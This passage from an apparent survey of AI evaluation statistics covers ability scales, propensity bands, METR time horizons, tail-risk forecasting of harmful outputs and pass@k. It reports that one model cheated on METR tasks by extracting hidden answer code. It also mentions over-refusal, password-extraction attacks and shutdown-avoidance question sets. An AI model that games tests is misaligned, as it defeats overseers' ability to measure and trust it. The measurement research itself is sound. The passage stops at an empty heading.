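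They describe ability as invariant to the task distribution, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Copying the level-5 questions changes how many there are but not what kinds there are. If evaluators replaced the level-5 chemistry questions with level-5 astronomy questions, and Llama did worse on them, its level-5 pass rate and its measured ability would both fall. The method removes the effect of the mix of levels, but it removes the effect of the mix of questions within a level only if those questions are about equally hard for the model.

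The abilities of the strongest models also depend more on how the researchers fit the curve. These models still pass many questions at level 5, and the battery contains few harder ones. To fit the curve, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight, so an ability above 5 is partly an extrapolation.

The rubrics are more convincing for predicting which questions a model will fail. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a predictor on the questions' 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor that knows only the model's average accuracy gives every question the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5. The table shows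 the average AUROCs across the models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Rubric levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The rubric levels predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less on new benchmarks. Even so, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to their set of questions, which leaves out some combinations of demands and has too few very hard questions. The results suggest that the rubrics identify something that makes questions hard across benchmarks, but are weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the predictor learns its own pattern from the demand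 levels instead of using those scores.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

The ability formula doesn't suit behavioural tendencies, which are called propensities in AI evaluation. Under the formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore give each question an *ideal band*, the range of a tendency within which a model will probably succeed.

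One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A very reckless model will choose the 1% chance of $500, and a slightly cautious one will take the certain $10. On a scale where higher values mean more risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

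Two logistic curves multiplied together, one rising at the lower end of the band, b_l, and one falling at the upper end, b_u, give the two-sided curve:

P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. With a = 1 and A = 1, the curve for the band from −3 to 1 peaks at only 78%, and a narrower band would have a lower peak. This is a flaw, because narrowing the band should reduce how much bias a model can have and still answer correctly, without making the question harder for an unbiased model. For example, a slight preference for red is enough to make a model choose a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but the preference would have to be much stronger if the blue pot held $200. An unbiased model should get both questions right.

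Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct for this by making the slope steeper for narrow bands and rescaling the curve. If r is half the width of the band, they use

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

with a′ in place of a in both logistic functions. The peak is now exactly 1. In the example, the probability of success is 100% at θ = −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If the upper end of the band moves off to infinity, too much of the tendency never causes a failure, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

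A peak of 100% makes sense only if the model can answer the question. The researchers therefore built sets of about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism* (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Each question has an option that appeals to each extreme, plus a third that no strongly biased model should choose. GPT-4.1 used rubrics to assign the ideal bands.

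The study tested twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1). Each model answered the questions without a system prompt and with seven system prompts meant to push the tendency to levels from −3 to +3. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the intended and measured levels was at least 0.9, but for one Qwen model it was only 0.30 on extraversion.

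Changing the system prompt changed θ, the measured tendency, often over most of the scale, even though the weights stayed the same. A tendency measured this way therefore belongs to the configuration rather than to the weights alone.

The paper also tests whether information about tendencies helps predict failures on other questions. The researchers first used 360 questions about supplied passages, only half of which could be answered from the passages. Adding the ideal band for ultracrepidarianism to predictors trained on the 18 ability demands raised average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70, depending on the system prompt.

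They then used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, none designed to measure tendencies. When they trained predictors on five benchmarks and tested them on the sixth, adding tendency labels raised AUROC by an average of 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the training data included questions from all six, the average gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). So tendencies added a little information about unfamiliar benchmarks. Because the predictors used labels on the questions rather than the θ values from the purpose-built sets, this is only indirect evidence that a θ measured on one test applies to another.

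*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics for 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, along with 8,376 questions. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band of levels on a seven-level scale. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to assign a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. An error of one level is large on this scale, but the errors mostly cancelled out, so the centre of the band moved by only 0.05 levels on average. Agreement was lowest for universalism, where only 54.4% of questions came within one level.

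This comparison checks whether two language models interpret the rubrics similarly. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet used the battery to measure an AI system and that there is no independent record of the correct band for any question. Rubric-based scales share this last limitation. Rewriting the description of level 4, or having a different model apply it, could change a measured natural-science ability of 4.3 without any change in the model under test.

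### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. This length is not the time the AI spends working, which is usually several times shorter on tasks it completes.

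In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) gives the formula

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of its curve. This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The difficulties come from people rather than from the models' results, so adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change them.

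The slope, however, is a property of the model rather than the task, so two models' curves can cross. A model's horizon for 80% success is h/4^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon and β is its slope. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, and another has 3 hours and a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are about 24 and 45 minutes, respectively, which reverses their order. The second model does better on tasks shorter than about two hours, and the first does better on longer ones. When METR predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit, a version with one slope for all models did best. With a common slope, the ranking would be the same for every mix of task lengths.

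The human times are uncertain. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. These professionals know less about the background than an employee would, so their times probably overestimate how long the work ordinarily takes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times are estimates, and METR's later analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

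Even an exact human time would not determine a model's chance of success on a task. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula gives it roughly even odds on all of them. Human time predicts the average over these tasks fairly well, but it predicts p(x) for any one of them poorly. The tasks are also mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that horizons in other fields are different but have grown similarly, and in its original study AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

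A few tasks can also change the result for one model much more than for others. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. Leaving them out reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86 to 100% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded 0 to 50% of the time.

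Opus 4.6 might have done well on those tasks because it had trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. The tasks involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of that type. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*, where a question is easier for some test-takers than for others of the same overall ability. It breaks Rasch's condition that each question has one difficulty for everyone. Human time cannot reveal the problem, because a task that takes people eight hours has t = 8 whichever model attempts it.

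A model's estimated horizon also depends on how the curve is fitted. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Because a single curve has to fit tasks of every length, failures on very short tasks can affect the estimate for long ones. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into passes. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

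METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It also considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because the suite has too few long tasks. In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original study's main authors writes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

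How cheating was scored had an even larger effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with the same runs giving three very different horizons. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

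| How METR scores detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, which makes 270 hours implausible as a measure of ability.

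Item response theory treats each result as a fixed success or failure, but here the grader's standard changed the estimated ability more than twentyfold. The usual method also gives the same score to a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly and a model that couldn't solve it, so the score combines ability with the tendency to cheat. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so a different prompt could change the measured horizon even if the model's programming skill stayed the same.

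### Whether rankings hold on another test

Models may keep the same ranking even when their scores change from test to test. The best-known evidence is from 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image recognition benchmark ImageNet, following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell, but their ranking largely held. Item response theory would predict this if the new images were harder and one underlying ability accounted for most of the differences between models.

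The assumption of a single ability is less plausible for language models. Zhou and colleagues compared the ability profiles of 15 models. The oldest had very low abilities and the newest had the highest, but the ranking of several models in between changed from one ability to another. Very large models were strong on knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step, including some small ones trained on a larger model's outputs, did better on logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information.

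One such model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, passed 74.8% of the whole battery, against 68.3% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. A battery with many more knowledge questions could put Llama ahead. Only a very unusual selection of questions could put Babbage-002, an old model that passed 10.2%, ahead of o1, which passed 84.3%. This suggests that rankings are fairly secure for models with very different scores and much less secure for close competitors, which buyers and regulators most need to compare. The evidence is less direct than that from the ImageNet experiment, though, because nobody here built a second test by the same procedure as the first.

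We have less reason to expect a stable ranking of models on behavioural tendencies. Neither direction on the two-sided curve is always better, so a cautious model can do better than a bold one on questions that reward caution and worse on questions that reward risk. The reversal in over-refusal between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that safety rankings can change in practice.

A single θ can mislead when a test measures several abilities at once. Suppose model A has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and model B has the reverse. With a = 1 and all questions at level 4, A passes 73% of knowledge questions and 27% of reasoning questions, and B's rates are the reverse. If two thirds of the questions are about knowledge, A scores 58% and B scores 42%, so an analyst who fits a single θ will conclude that A is more able. If two thirds are about reasoning, the same analyst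 will conclude that B is. θ combines the two abilities, and the test determines how much each one counts.

Reporting the abilities separately avoids this problem and can also explain particular failures. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its average ability is well above the average demand. But a list of abilities doesn't rank models in a single order. To predict whether A or B will fail less often in a particular use, an evaluator has to know how much knowledge and how much reasoning the queries require.

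## How failures are spread across queries

Even when evaluators know which queries will occur and how often, a failure rate does not show how the failures are spread across those queries. The spread matters to developers who want to repair the model and to users who ask the same question more than once.

### Two models with the same rate

Suppose that model A fails 1% of the time on every query. Model B always fails on 1% of queries, weighted by D, and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate R(D) of 1%. If evaluators draw 100 queries at random and collect one output for each, the chance of at least one failure is

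1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%

for either model. With A, each output has a 1% chance of failing. With B, each query has a 1% chance of being a bad one. The number of failures follows the same distribution for both models, so this test can't tell them apart, and neither could a test of a million queries with one output each.

If the evaluators instead draw one query and ask it 100 times, A still has a 63.4% chance of failing at least once. B has a 1% chance, because it fails only if the query is a bad one, and then it fails all 100 times.

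| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure on 100 random queries, one output each | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| At least one failure on one random query, 100 outputs | 63.4% | 1% |
| Two failures on one random query, two outputs | 0.01% | 1% |

As the last row shows, two outputs per query are enough to distinguish the models, given enough queries. The chance that both outputs fail is the average of p(x)², which equals R² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p across queries. Singh and Singh (2026) prove more generally, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, that failure counts from n outputs on each randomly drawn query let evaluators learn the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, and nothing more about the spread. One output per query therefore gives only the average of p, which is R(D). More queries make the estimates of these averages more precise,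 but learning the averages of higher powers of p requires more outputs per query.

Developers could repair B by finding the bad queries and training the model on them or blocking them, but A has no such set of queries. Users who get a wrong answer from A can usually get a right one by asking again, while B will fail again. With harmful requests, anyone who asks A about 100 times can expect a harmful answer, but only people who find a bad query can get one from B.

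### Thousands of outputs per query

Real models fall between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they generated one output per request by always picking the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

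Sampling more outputs also reversed the ranking of two models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 outputs per request. An evaluator comparing the safety of two models therefore has to specify how many times a user may ask.

Part of the increase may come from the change in temperature, which is a change of configuration. Grading errors also matter more here than in an ordinary test. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, about 63% of requests would show at least one "failure" among their 10,000 outputs, even for a model that never produced a harmful one. For Olmo, the grader's error rate can't have been much above 2 in 100,000 if it was the same on every request, because that rate alone would account for Olmo's entire 17.9%. The grader may have made more errors on other models' outputs. An estimate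 of p(x) is less sensitive to these errors than a count of requests with at least one failure, because a grader error rate of 1 in 10,000 shifts p(x) by only 0.0001.

Ten thousand outputs per query is too expensive for most tests, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful output by

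(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model)

If the original model produces a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model produces it with probability 0.1, each time the altered model gives that answer counts as 0.001 of a failure. Harmless outputs count as zero. The average over all the altered model's outputs estimates p(x) for the original model. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The method requires access to the model's weights.

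Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could also test how much p(x) depends on wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. Rewording often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful of the 25 versions. A precise measurement of p(x) for one query may therefore be a poor guide to p(x) for another query with the same meaning.

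### Risks that appear only at scale

A test may contain a thousand queries, while a popular product may receive billions. If R(D) is one in a million, a billion queries will produce a thousand failures on average. R(D) is hard to estimate when the test contains no failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small models that always pick the most likely token, so p(x) was 0 or 1, as with model B. The task was to estimate how often a string of tokens drawn at random from a specified distribution would make the model produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these cases. The best method was importance sampling over inputs, which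 searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for having searched.

In actual use, nobody can specify the distribution of queries so exactly, and most products sample their outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this sampling in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query that produced no failure in a test may still have a failure probability p(x) of 0.001 or 0.01, and these small probabilities provide information about worse queries that the test did not include. The researchers call p(x) the query's *elicitation probability* and use it to define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries.

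*Worst-query risk* is the largest p(x) among the n queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one output to each query:

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ))

Model A has a worst-query risk of 1% however many queries it receives, and its behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. Model B's worst-query risk is 100% once it receives a bad query, and its behaviour frequency is 1%. For 100 queries, A's aggregate risk is 63.4%. B's is 100% if the queries include a bad one and 0 otherwise, which averages 63.4% over random draws. If the queries are drawn independently from D, the average aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − R(D))ⁿ, however p(x) is spread.

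The spread still affects whether a test can reveal R(D). Suppose that one query in 100,000 always fails and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a deployment of a million queries will produce ten on average.

### Extending the line

To forecast the highest values of p(x), Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

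using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −1.93 at p = 0.001 to −1.53 at 0.01 and 0.37 at 0.5. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it.

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

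log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The next line in the paper has log n − b, which doesn't follow; it should be log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method and gives the formula with the plus sign. The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)).

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.01. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For n = 100,000, Q is about −0.72, so the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will have a failure probability above 0.13. With the misprinted sign, that threshold would be 0.99.

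The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with how a language model's validation loss (its prediction error on text kept out of training) falls with more training computation or text. The analogy is suggestive but not a proof, and their evidence is mostly that the forecasts work.

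The method also needs p(x) to rise gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. If a test of model B happens to include no bad queries, every p(x) in it is zero, so there is no line to extend.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of them as a test and up to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying them. For most forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one harmful output chosen in advance, or of a key word within it. This calculation takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way the model could give the same information.

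They compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and fits the curve to the whole test. The table gives the average size of the error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
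| Behaviour frequency, 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly improves on the baseline but is still imprecise for worst-query risk, since an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Its average error for worst-query risk fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the baseline's fell by 0.08.

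Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they can lead a developer to think a release is safe. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline 72% of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the method is biased towards overestimates and the baseline towards underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum partly attribute the method's bias to the standard way of estimating how rare each of the highest scores is. It makes the fitted line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high.

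Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to ordinary testing, in which they sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The method's predictions of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the method correctly predicted a value above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

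In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The average forecast error for individual questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts would be most useful when no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, and in those cases the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The researchers caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended responses.

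### More queries of the same kind

The formula for Q includes n, the number of queries, but has no term for a change in D. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution. Their method therefore forecasts what happens when users send more queries of the same kind, but other methods are needed when users start sending different ones. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may use it in new ways. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

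Even with a single distribution, a small test can miss an important kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. Without an attack in the small sample, the line through its highest scores reflected only ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low.

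They found the same bias with real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. This seriously qualifies the 34% figure, which came from queries that one model generated from a fixed set of instructions. Real traffic is more varied, so a small sample of it is more likely to leave out the kinds of query most likely to cause failures.

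Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny difference between the test and deployment distributions can make the forecast wrong by any amount once the deployment is large enough. A kind of query too rare to noticeably change the average can still determine the worst case.

They propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password test, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They describe the shape of the tail (how the highest scores are distributed) as a property of the model once the input distribution is fixed. The input distribution must be fixed because the fitted values a and b, like R(D), depend on the queries as well as on the configuration.

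Other researchers have returned to precisely estimating the probability of a single rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues Wu and Hilton's work on random inputs and deterministic models, and describes the method of Jones and colleagues as better suited to anticipating when failures will emerge at scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for the worst prompts can show where a model fails, but not how probable those prompts are. To estimate that probability, evaluators have to specify the prompt distribution independently of the search.

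### Success after repeated attempts

The spread of p(x) also determines how much a model gains from trying again. Suppose that a failure is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, that the model makes k independent attempts, and that a checker can recognise a correct answer. The model then fails on problem x only if every attempt fails, which has probability p(x)ᵏ. The average failure rate after k attempts is

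Σ D(x) p(x)ᵏ

and researchers call one minus this quantity *pass@k*. With two attempts, model A's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while B's stays at 1% however often it tries.

On any one problem that the model can sometimes solve, the failure rate after k attempts falls exponentially with k, since each further attempt multiplies it by p(x). The average over a whole benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a *power law*, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some positive b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

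Let s = 1 − p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If s is 0.5 for every problem, the model fails on 50% of first attempts and fails all of its first 10 attempts on 0.1% of problems. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model also fails on 50% of first attempts, but the share of problems on which it fails all of its first k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% for 10 attempts and about 1% for 100.

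The slow decline comes from the hardest problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with s well above 1/k, and most of those with s well below 1/k remain unsolved. If s is spread evenly, the share of problems below 1/k is 1/k, so the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/k. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near s = 0 is proportional to sᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. The exponent therefore depends on how many of the benchmark's problems are nearly impossible for the model, and adding more of them would change it.

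The researchers tested this on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using thousands of attempts by models from the Pythia family. With repeated attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems, but the average across problems fell as a power law. The success rates were concentrated near zero, as predicted. A benchmark without such a concentration shouldn't produce a power law. In separate data, the researchers found one model whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law because its success rates lacked this concentration.

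*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that, under a power law, a model has to multiply its number of attempts by 2^(1/b) to halve its failure rate. With b = 0.5, each halving takes four times as many attempts. As in model B, the average failure rate also can't fall below the share of benchmark problems that the model can never solve, however many attempts it makes.

Running many attempts on each problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the results from a few. The usual method draws a straight line through the averages on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the points on the line aren't independent, because they all come from the same outputs, and that the power law may appear only with more attempts than the data include. They instead assume that the problems'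 success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also make more attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They assume that attempts at a problem are independent and have the same chance of success, so their method doesn't cover models that learn from their mistakes or attackers who adapt to refusals.

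Singh and Singh's result limits any such forecast. With 16 outputs per problem, evaluators can learn the averages of p up to p¹⁶, but the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is the average of p¹⁰⁰⁰. Singh and Singh calculated the range of 1,000-attempt failure rates compatible with the same 16-output results on the 128 MATH problems. Even without sampling noise, the highest rate was 183 times the lowest for Llama-3-8B and 2,612 times the lowest for Llama-3-70B. With 64 outputs per problem, the range shrank to about 3%.

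A forecaster must assume something about the shape of the distribution to choose a value within that range, and the assumption may be wrong. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model solved 126 of them in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. Nearly all the failures left after 1,000 attempts would come from that problem. By one of Singh and Singh's reference estimates, the beta-distribution forecast of the remaining failure rate was too low by a factor of at least 85.

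## Estimating the failure rate in actual use

Tail forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kind of queries as in the test, only more of them. Users usually send a different mix, and buyers and regulators want to know the failure rate on that mix. Software engineers worked on the same problem long before language models existed, and they disagreed about whether a program can have a failure rate at all.

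### Whether a deterministic program can have a failure rate

A program that always gives the same output for the same input doesn't wear out. If it calculates tax wrongly for one kind of household, it does so every time, and running it a million times doesn't make it more likely to fail for others. Some engineers conclude that software has design mistakes but no failure rate. They reserve that term for parts like valves, which break at unpredictable times.

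*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) studies programs in which each run takes one input and produces one result that doesn't depend on earlier runs. The inputs on which the program violates its specification form its *failure set*. The failure rate is the total probability of the failure set under the input distribution D, as it is for a language model that always picks the most likely token. The paper extends this approach to interactive programs by treating a whole sequence of inputs as one input, much as a query to a language model includes the earlier conversation.

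Engineers then need to know how often each input arrives. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines a system's *operational profile* as a quantitative description of how people will use it. In practice, this is a list of the system's operations with a probability for each. Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone product, in which 15% of operations are fax calls. Suppose the software mishandles one fax call in 1,000 and nothing else. Its failure rate is 0.15 × 0.001, or 15 in 100,000. If fax calls fall to 1% of operations, the failure rate falls to 1 in 100,000, even though the software is the same.

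Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Once the specification is fixed, the program alone determines which inputs make it fail, with no randomness involved. But the program has a failure rate only for a given pattern of use. Briand's (2010) lecture slides on software reliability likewise define reliability for a specified environment.

In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked a mailing list of safety specialists whether a machine learning model has failure modes and failure rates. Two standards committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, were then drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft. Pai reported the same split as over conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had accepted that machine learning models have both, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

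Pai's complaint is fair. A trained network that labels runway images can be just as deterministic as a hand-written program, in which case it also has only a failure set, and its failure rate per landing depends on the airports and the weather. The agency might have had a practical reason to treat the two kinds of software differently, since developers of conventional software can hope to remove every known failure, while developers of trained models expect some errors to remain and measure them statistically. But this difference in how people manage failures doesn't give either kind of software a failure rate that is independent of its inputs.

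### Testing like a user and testing like a debugger

In *operational testing*, testers draw inputs at random from an operational profile, with the frequencies expected in use, and wait for failures. In *debug testing*, they look for failures deliberately, for example by trying extreme values or overloading the system. Frankl and colleagues compare the two by how reliable the program is after developers fix what the testing found.

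Suppose a program has two groups of failing inputs. Users hit the first group once in 1,000 runs and the second once in a million. An operational test of 1,000 inputs has a 63% chance of finding the first group and almost no chance of finding the second. A debug test aimed at unusual inputs has a 20% chance of finding the first and a 90% chance of finding the second. The debug test is more likely to find at least one group (92% versus 63%). But once the failures found are repaired, the program will fail on average about 80 times in 100,000 runs after the debug test and 37 times after the operational test.

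Debug testing can also do better. If the testers' hunches gave them a 90% chance of finding the first group, the average failure rate after repairs would be about 10 in 100,000. Frankl and colleagues construct cases in which each method wins, and conclude that there is no simple answer to which is better for improving a program. But only operational testing provides a sound basis for estimating the program's failure rate.

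Many safety tests of language models are debug tests in this sense. OpenAI's difficult conversations, for example, came from a search for failures, so the 17.8% harassment rate on them depends on how skilfully people searched.

Frankl and colleagues also doubt that a program contains a definite number of faults. Engineers usually identify a fault by the change that removed a failure, but many other changes would have removed it, and another team might have chosen one that removed other failures too. They therefore describe *failure regions*, which are sets of failing inputs that a given change eliminates. This description also suits language models, because retraining can remove a set of failures without anyone finding a faulty part. On this view, the set of inputs on which a program fails belongs to the program, but a count of its faults depends partly on who repaired it.

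### Reweighting a test result

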